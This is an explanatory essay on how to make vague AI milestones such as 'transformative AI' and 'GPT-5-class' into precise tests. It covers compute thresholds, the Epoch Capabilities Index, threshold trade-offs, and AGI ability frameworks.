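# Measurable Tests for Transformative AI

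## What the vague criteria say and what a precise test needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change in society comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky gave the term this meaning in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted to discuss AI's possible impact without first settling whether machines could have humanlike minds. Researchers, companies and governments have since used the word "transformative", often for much smaller changes.

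Two looser phrases serve as similar criteria. People call a model "GPT-5-class" when it is about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Before then, the label meant whatever generation would follow GPT-4. People also call a model acceptable because it caused "no significant societal disruption". Both criteria are informal, with no known author or agreed definition. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a successor, reports a score of 98% on the top tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, so "GPT-5-class" now describes models some way behind the frontier.

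People base decisions on all three phrases. A company has to decide whether a model is fit to release. A legislature has to define which models a law covers, and *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that this definition sets both the scope of the law and the authority of the agency enforcing it. Forecasters need to know what they are forecasting. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outdoing human workers at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, cites that 69-year gap as an effect of how the question was worded. Anyone who wants to pause AI development, or promises to, has to name the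 event that would trigger the pause.

### Karnofsky's definitions and the three levels

Karnofsky gave a rough definition and a detailed one. The rough definition is the comparison with the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because it "leaves a great deal of room for judgment", he added the detailed version, under which AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

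- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or that earned over half of the world's wages.
- It is itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

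Karnofsky called the detailed definition "far from precise" and noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. For example, AI could be able to do the work behind half the world's wages but cause no revolution because it went unused, perhaps for legal reasons. AI that couldn't work alone might also multiply what human scientists could achieve and help them set off a revolution, yet fit none of the three descriptions.

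The jobs-and-wages description is the only one anyone could check before the transition, since the other two depend on what turns out to have caused it. It also has a fixed base year, so jobs invented after 2016 do not change the test. The "or" still makes it imprecise, because pay differs enormously between countries. AI that could do most of the world's well-paid office work might meet the wage criterion but not the jobs criterion.

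Readers tend to underestimate the scale Karnofsky had in mind. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, partly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something far smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution is much larger on those charts than the changes associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third "industrial revolutions".

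Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, put the smaller changes in a separate category. After reviewing the economic history of technology, they concluded that all transformative changes are practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Removing electricity now, for instance, would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Transformative changes differ in breadth (how many parts of life they reach) and in extremity (how large they are for their time), which gives three levels.

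| Level | Kind of change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, mainly within one domain such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to reach most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Equally broad, and extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

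Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "*radically* transformative AI". They use plain "transformative AI" for a lower bar. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is transformative, because one requires an impact comparable to the steam age and the other only an impact comparable to the light bulb.

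The levels are useful for sorting changes, but they aren't yet a test. Breadth and extremity have no units. A bigger problem is that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define every level by the *potential* for change. Their reason is sound, since nobody can be certain in advance what a type of AI will bring about, and the definition lets them classify AI before its effects appear. But no observation can show whether a classification is right, because a system that has changed nothing so far may still have the potential to. They concede that claims about which AI developments lead to which level are likely to be highly subjective.

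### Capability criteria and outcome criteria

A capability criterion, such as "GPT-5-class", concerns what a system can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it that way. An outcome criterion, such as "no significant societal disruption", concerns what has happened in the world because of the system. Karnofsky's rough definition concerns outcomes, while his detailed one mixes the two.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) split the same way, between capability and economic effects. *AGI*, an overview by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the common meaning as a system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It also lists economic definitions, such as world economic growth of 10% and profits of $100 billion, the latter reportedly from OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

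Sarma and colleagues add deployment as a stage between capability and impact. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that built the system; then people deploy it in widely used products; then productivity, labour markets or national security measurably change. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. It is unclear whether AI will take as long, given that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch.

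Nobody can check an outcome criterion until the outcome has occurred. People have to use the system, its effects need time to show up in statistics, and someone has to establish that the system caused them. The last step may be the hardest. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no clear evidence that any single technology has by itself produced change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and historians disagree even about steam power, the obvious candidate. The Institute for Law & AI warns that impact-based terms such as "transformative" may be applicable only in retrospect, which makes them a poor fit for regulation. Before a model is released, and ideally before anyone builds it, a regulator would like to know whether a rule covers it.

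Capability criteria avoid the wait but are indirect. Benchmarks can show that a model performs narrow tasks, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, the broad real-world abilities that cause the most concern may be difficult to verify in a laboratory. The capability is then a measurable proxy for the thing one cares about, and someone has to argue that the two are correlated.

### Explication

Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, describes the procedure. One starts with an inexact concept, the explicandum, and uses examples to single out which of its uses matter for the purpose at hand. One then replaces it with a more exact concept, the explicatum. Carnap wanted the explicatum to be exact, similar to the old concept in its intended uses, and fruitful,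 meaning that it should help people state laws and connect to established theories. Once it met those requirements, it should also be as simple as possible. All four requirements are matters of degree.

An explicatum can be less similar to the everyday concept if that makes it more fruitful. For example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales, but biologists found a concept that excluded them more fruitful. Concepts often become more exact in steps, from "warm" to "warmer than" to a temperature in degrees. No explicatum is uniquely correct, and several can coexist for different purposes.

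Carnap's work on confirmation shows why one might want several precise definitions of a vague term. When scientists say that evidence E "confirms" a hypothesis H, they can mean that H is probable given E, so that P(H | E) exceeds some threshold, or that E has made H more probable than it was, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1% to 5% confirms it in the second sense but not the first. Carl Hempel had shown that apparently harmless assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced this absurd result to assumptions that used the word in different senses. The word "transformative" can cause similar confusion when one premise of an argument concerns what AI could do and the next concerns what it has done.

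Other writers have since applied the method to AI. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) uses Carnap's four criteria to compare rival definitions of intelligence. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that choosing a metric for a concept such as fairness is a way of redesigning the concept.

Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems are products of vague language, so nothing is lost by replacing them with clearer ones. That reply seems much weaker for tests of AI. Societal disruption is a real concern, and if a test replaces it with a count of incident reports, the concern can remain even after a perfect score.

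A legal term can be precise and still fail to match the goal it stands in for, a problem the Institute for Law & AI calls "governance misspecification". One of its examples is the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which aimed to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. Its drafters wrote that aim as a ban on placing them "in orbit", which didn't match it closely enough. The Soviet Union then developed a system that could put nuclear weapons into space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. Another example is the United States' export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, which initially set a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade.

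### The six parts of a test

Exactness, for a test that has to return a yes or a no, comes down to fixing six things. Deciding whether a patient has a fever involves all of them:

- the quantity, or what one measures (body temperature);
- the instrument that measures it (a thermometer under the tongue);
- the threshold at which the verdict changes (38 °C, say);
- the comparison group and the conditions (a resting adult who has not just had a hot drink);
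- the time window (one reading, or readings over two days);
- the judge, who applies the rule and announces the verdict (a nurse).

Claims about AI usually leave several of these open. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three hidden parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The threshold differs depending on whether the comparison is with the median adult, a well-educated adult or a domain expert. Aguilera Briones also asks that the threshold be set before the results come in, that any revision apply only to later cases, and that a record be kept of who certifies success and what they stand to gain from it.

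To show how much the open parts matter, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against five families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on levels of capability, psychometric profiles or the efficiency of learning new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI had replaced labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well differ for the models of late 2026, but the finding that the definitions disagree on the same evidence is more durable.

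### False alarms and misses

Even a complete test makes mistakes. It can produce a false alarm, which is a yes for a system that lacks the property, or a miss, which is a no for a system that has it. Lawyers call definitions with these errors overinclusive and underinclusive, respectively. Lowering the threshold generally produces more false alarms and fewer misses, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

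Let p be the probability, on the available evidence, that a model has some dangerous capability. Let F be the loss from treating a harmless model as dangerous, and M the loss from treating a dangerous model as harmless. Taking precautions has an expected loss of (1 − p)F, and going without them has an expected loss of pM. Precautions therefore have the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than F/(F + M). This threshold is 50% if the two losses are equal, and 10% if M is nine times F.

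OpenAI reasoned in roughly this way when it released GPT-5. Its threshold for "High" capability was that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met this threshold, but it treated the reasoning version as High anyway and turned on the associated safeguards, accepting a possible false alarm to avoid a miss.

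The same leniency would not suit a contract that transfers rights when AGI arrives, because a false alarm would give one party rights it has not earned. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition can rationally tolerate false positives if it is used to trigger early protection, but not if it is used to reach a final public verdict. A model may then consistently count as dangerous enough for safeguards even though nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Sarma and colleagues also match the evidence to the purpose. They would base labour and education policy on observed economic effects, but security measures on capabilities, because a dangerous capability can matter before many people have access to it. An outcome criterion is useless as an alarm on release day, because a new model has had no time to cause any outcome that would trigger it.

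### A worked example: "as much as electricity did"

Suppose someone proposes to watch for AI that changes society as much as electricity did. This criterion sounds more definite than "transformative", and it matches the middle level in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme. How many of the six parts does it supply?

The criterion does not specify a quantity to measure. Electricity changed factory output, lighting, communication and medicine, and "as much as" does not pick one of them or give a rule for adding them up. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest a pervasive rise in economic productivity as a key indicator for this level, but acknowledge that productivity alone oversimplifies. Without a defined quantity, there is also no way to choose a measuring instrument, since official productivity statistics would suit one reading and surveys of how people spend their day would suit another.

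The phrase seems to contain a threshold, electricity's own effect, but nobody can use it until someone has measured that effect. This is hard because electricity spread alongside steel, telephones and the internal combustion engine. The phrase also only partly defines the comparison group. Electricity is the comparison, but the phrase leaves open which country to look at, and whether to compare electric light with gas light or with darkness.

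The vague criteria set no time window, and the choice of window can reverse the result. Electricity would have failed a test that looked for productivity gains across American manufacturing ten years after the first factories adopted it. Finally, the criteria don't specify a judge. An AI company, a statistics office or a panel of economic historians could fill the role, but some would have a greater stake in the result than others.

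A repaired version might require that, within thirty years of its first commercial use, AI raise output per hour in American manufacturing by at least as much as electrification did over the same span. A panel of economic historians that both sides of the dispute had accepted in advance would decide whether it had. AI could fail this test, but the test omits much of what the original phrase covered, since it would exclude AI that remade schools, courts and friendships but left factories unchanged. And because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank electricity below the industrial revolution, AI that passed could still fall well short of transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

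## Defining a "GPT-5-class" model by compute, benchmark scores or comparison

"GPT-5-class" has at least three plausible readings, which put different models in the class. It could mean a model that took about as much computation to train as GPT-5, one that scores about as well on benchmarks, or one that is no more capable than GPT-5 in a direct comparison. The label should still be easier to make precise than "as much as electricity did", because GPT-5 exists and people can test it.

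### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Outsiders usually estimate it in one of two ways. If they know the model's size, they multiply its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six, since training takes about six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If they know the hardware, they multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

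Two laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then assess and reduce those risks, among other duties, though it can try to rebut the presumption. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it before training begins, unlike a benchmark score.

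The number after "GPT" used to track training compute fairly well. OpenAI had scaled up training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern.

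Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure it labels "speculative". This is about three times its estimate for GPT-4, roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4.5, which came out between the two, took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 according to *Notes and updates on GPT 5*, or around 2 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-5 therefore probably took less compute than GPT-4.5.

The reason was a change in how companies trained models. Epoch AI explains that until about September 2024, most language models took 100 times as much compute for pre-training (learning to predict huge amounts of text) as for post-training (shaping the result for use). Researchers then developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and extra post-training improved performance much more than before. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods cut the pre-training needed for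 a given level of performance by a factor of ten. In its example, $2 million of post-training and $20 million of pre-training could achieve what had previously taken $2 million and $200 million. Competition left OpenAI short of time, so it applied these methods to a smaller model than GPT-4.5. Reasoning models also do more of their computing while answering, which a count of training compute leaves out.

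A definition by compute also depends on which model OpenAI chose to call GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI had been satisfied enough to give it that name, "GPT-5-class" would now mean about three times as much compute.

Epoch AI's table of models from August 2026 lets readers compare compute with capability. The last column below gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

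| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Legal lines crossed | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | EU and California | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | EU only | 150.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | EU only | 141.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Neither | 149.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Neither | 148.4 |

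If these estimates are right, GPT-5 falls below California's compute threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost the same score and falls just below the European threshold. Grok 4 took about fifty times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and scored lower. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5, so the legal thresholds may still cover the largest new models, but they will not cover the efficient ones that reach the same ability a few months later.

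Deciding which compute to count is also hard. Epoch AI's figures cover only the final training run, but the experiments that lead up to it can use far more compute. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. When developers use a large model to write training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total.

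GPT-5's reception reflected people's expectation that it would be a much bigger model. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, reported a consensus among testers he trusted that it was an incremental improvement. The mathematician Daniel Litt did not find it noticeably better for his work. But the gain over GPT-4 was large. Epoch AI compared the models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it 50% of the time. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's.

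Both impressions make sense given the models OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, puts GPT-4 at 1.60 on its raw scale, the reasoning model o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. People who compared GPT-5 with o3 saw a small step because OpenAI had already made almost seven-eighths of the improvement by the time it released o3, four months before GPT-5.

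### A capability index

A single benchmark is a poor basis for the "GPT-5-class" label, because each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Two models of different ability will both score 0% if the test is far too hard for them, and nearly 100% if it is too easy. Developers also test their models on different benchmarks, so two models may have few benchmarks in common.

The ECI gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

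score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's methodology page compares two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model's expected score rises from 39% at an ECI of 140 to 59% at 150. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it rises from 25% to 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that level much better, but is less informative about models far above or below it.

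None of these numbers is known at the start. A score of 60% could come from a strong model on a hard benchmark or a weak model on an easy one, so capability and difficulty have to be estimated together. This is possible because some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old benchmark and 30% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. The formula then puts A 22 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 8.5 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is about 30 points harder. Model B has only taken the new benchmark, and scores 70%. That puts B 8.5 points above the new benchmark's difficulty, and so 17 points above A. The formula also predicts that B would score 98% on the old benchmark.

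Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They did not use release dates or training compute in the fit.

The fit cannot determine where the scale starts or how big a point is. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, because only the difference C − D matters. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes would change nothing either. Epoch AI removes this freedom by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Any other model's score is then

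ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

For example, the paper's raw scores were 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.51 for o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Those scores would put o3 at 146.7, close to the 147.1 in Epoch AI's later table.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a Bayesian version of the calculation, which Epoch AI switched to in November 2026. It produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. The published ECI is the mean, with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the model's capability if the assumptions hold. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their scores, and every other model's interval is relative to those scores. In the August table, from before the switch, GPT-5 still had an interval,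 from 147.3 to 156.3.

The index has weaknesses that matter for a threshold. An unchanged model's score can move when Epoch AI adds data. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8, and the August table lists it at 140.9. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 at first and 169 by November. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticises how the new version treats scores of exactly 0% or 100%. The method can't handle these scores, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%, and the results depend on that replacement.

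The spacing of the points also depends partly on assumptions. *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Epoch AI says that ECI scores are meaningful only when compared between models. It also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) may do so more aggressively. If so, their models are somewhat weaker than their scores suggest.

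### Comparison with a named model

Since only comparisons are meaningful, a rule could drop the scale and require that a model be "no more capable than X". The rule would still have to specify the tests, the margin and the version of X.

Which of two models counts as more capable can depend on the choice of tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 soon after Astra's release. Astra scored higher on the general index, 166 to 164, but lower on software engineering, 164 to 167. Someone worried about automated programming would therefore class Astra as "no more capable than Fable 5.1", even though it is more capable on the general index.

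A margin is necessary because nobody can measure capability exactly. The Bayesian ECI gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 99% for Astra over Fable 5.1, but only 72% for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose a rule lets a model Y through only if the probability that Y is more capable than X is below 5%. Then even a perfect copy of X would fail, since the probability that it is better would be about 50%. The rule needs an allowance, d, so that Y passes if

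P(capability of Y > capability of X + d) < 5%

A larger d lets more models through by mistake, while a smaller one means that even a harmless model needs more testing to pass. The 5% puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a rule that blocked Y only when a regulator was 95% sure that Y exceeded X would let through most of the uncertain cases.

"GPT-5" also refers to a family of models plus a router that assigns each request to one of them. In the August table, GPT-5 Pro scores 150.5, GPT-5 mini 145.8 and GPT-5 nano 140.9, a range of almost ten points. Users can also set how long a model reasons before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the original anchor at 150 was GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. The August table gives each model one score regardless of this setting. GPT-5 therefore appears as 150 at both medium and high effort,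 and a rule based on the table could not separate the two settings.

Safeguards further complicate the comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has approved. A new model could match what Fable will do for the public and still be far less capable than Mythos.

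Even a well-specified comparison can fail if X keeps changing. Suppose a company may release any model that scores within five points of its previous one. OpenAI's main models rose from 150 (GPT-5) to 153.8 (GPT-5.2), 156.2 (GPT-5.4), 158.6 (GPT-5.5), 162 (GPT-5.6 Sol) and an initial 166 (Astra). Each release would have passed because every step was under five points, yet Astra scored 16 points above GPT-5. Rules that exempt models "similarly safe" to existing ones could drift in the same way. Keeping X fixed prevents the drift, but the rule then becomes outdated.

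### A worked example: within five points of 150

Defining "GPT-5-class" as an ECI score from 145 to 155 would specify most of the six parts of a test. The quantity would be general capability as the ECI defines it, the instrument would be Epoch AI's set of benchmarks, and the judge would be Epoch AI. The rule would also have to specify a dated version of the index, because the scores change.

Five points is a sizeable margin. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so a model at the top of the class could handle tasks about four times as long as one at the bottom.

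The class includes some models that came out before GPT-5, such as o3 and Grok 4, both at 147.1. It excludes GPT-5 nano despite the name. One of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, released two weeks before GPT-5, scores 144.95 and misses the cutoff by 0.05 points. Its interval runs from 141.9 to 151.9, so it could belong on either side of the cutoff. A regulator could require the whole interval to lie inside the class, but hardly any model would then qualify, because the intervals in the August table are typically nine or ten points wide.

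The best models soon scored above the GPT-5 class. The top ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which gaining five points takes a little over four months. The gain actually took six months, until Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, scored 155.6 and 155.9. By contrast, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release, and no model has led for as long since.

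GPT-6 Astra scores 169, which is 19 points above GPT-5. On the earlier trend, that gain would have taken about 16 months, but OpenAI released the model after 13. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, a gain that would have taken more than 20 months on the same trend but took 15. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is above the trend but is only one data point. The trend is also fairly recent. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that it roughly doubled in steepness in 2024 because OpenAI's models sped up, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Anyone who uses 14 points a year to predict how long a threshold will last should expect to be wrong by some months.

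Open-weight models entered the class soon after GPT-5's release. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 146.1 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.4 the following April, eight months after GPT-5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models were five ECI points behind the closed models on 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5, a closed model, had scored 161 in June, so the best open-weight model was probably at 156 or higher, just above the class.

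The gap has not widened much since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Raschka used a different index from the ECI, but if the two roughly agree, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have an ECI in the low 160s. The lag is longer in some fields. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

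GPT-5-class performance has also become cheap. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If that rate applied to GPT-5's abilities generally, work that cost $30 when GPT-5 came out would cost about $1 sixteen months later.

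### What happens to a rule for frontier models

If a law written in August 2025 had used "GPT-5-class" to mean the most capable models in the world, the term would no longer describe those models. If the law covered only scores from 145 to 155, it would include Kimi K2.6 but exempt the higher-scoring Claude Fable 5.2. Removing the upper limit would bring Fable 5.2 back in, but the law would then also cover a growing number of cheap models from small developers, many of whom could not afford the audits that a frontier company can.

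Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose. If a model at 145 can help someone do serious harm, it can still do so after fifty other models have caught up, and its low price makes the harm more likely. A fixed floor is right for preventing such harm, but it is hard to enforce. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that once an ability appears in the leading models, almost anyone will probably be able to get it without restrictions within a year. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use. Controlling a few companies is therefore enough for about a year, after which a law of this kind has to rely on defences that work no matter who runs the model.

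If the purpose is to watch whatever is newest and least understood, the threshold should move with the frontier. A law could cover any model within five points of the best current score, which would keep the number of regulated companies small and never go out of date. But it would also exempt models whose abilities hadn't changed, because a better model had been released. Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 166 in October 2026. Astra led with 169 on 8 November, so the threshold would have been 164 and the law would have covered both models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the next day, which would have raised the threshold to 169 and exempted them.

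## Tests of human-level breadth

A threshold tied to the best current model moves whenever a better one comes out. Human ability changes far more slowly, which is one reason definitions of AGI usually compare AI with people. To turn such a definition into a test, someone has to list the abilities that count, choose the people to compare against, and decide how to combine the results into one verdict. The main proposals differ on all three choices.

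### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. The examples in the table come from the paper and date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
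|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None yet |

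"Skilled adults" means people who already have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. This makes the 50th percentile harder to reach than it sounds, because the median person who can do calculus is much better at it than the median adult.

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on "most" cognitive tasks, including learning a new skill. Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" best matched many existing definitions of AGI. They thought OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, was closer to "Exceptional AGI". Two people who both want "human-level" AI may therefore have in mind systems that are two levels apart.

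The percentiles are exact, but the tasks are not listed, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that unambiguous ratings will need a standard list. Without one, whether a system is Competent at "most" tasks depends on how the tasks are chosen and divided. Suppose a list has 30 language tasks and 20 visual tasks, and a system is Competent at all the language tasks and none of the visual ones. It passes because it is Competent at 60% of the tasks. If someone splits each visual task in two, the same system is Competent at only 30 of 70 tasks, or 43%, and fails.

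### Two lists of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into the ten broad abilities of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which abilities tend to go together in people's test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with an "AGI Score" of 100% is an AGI.

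| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Another version of the paper gives GPT-5 a score of 58%. The zero for memory storage comes from tests such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day or the plot of a film the model saw the previous weekend.

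Task descriptions with examples define the ten abilities, and people grade the systems by hand using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this approach to stay useful longer than a fixed dataset, which a developer can train on, but two graders may give the same model different scores. Full marks are also a higher standard than the definition suggests, because they represent mastery of every area on the list, which most people with a degree don't have.

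*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's successor to its Levels of AGI. It also uses ten abilities, called faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. An evaluator would test the system on each faculty with tasks it has not seen before. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty.

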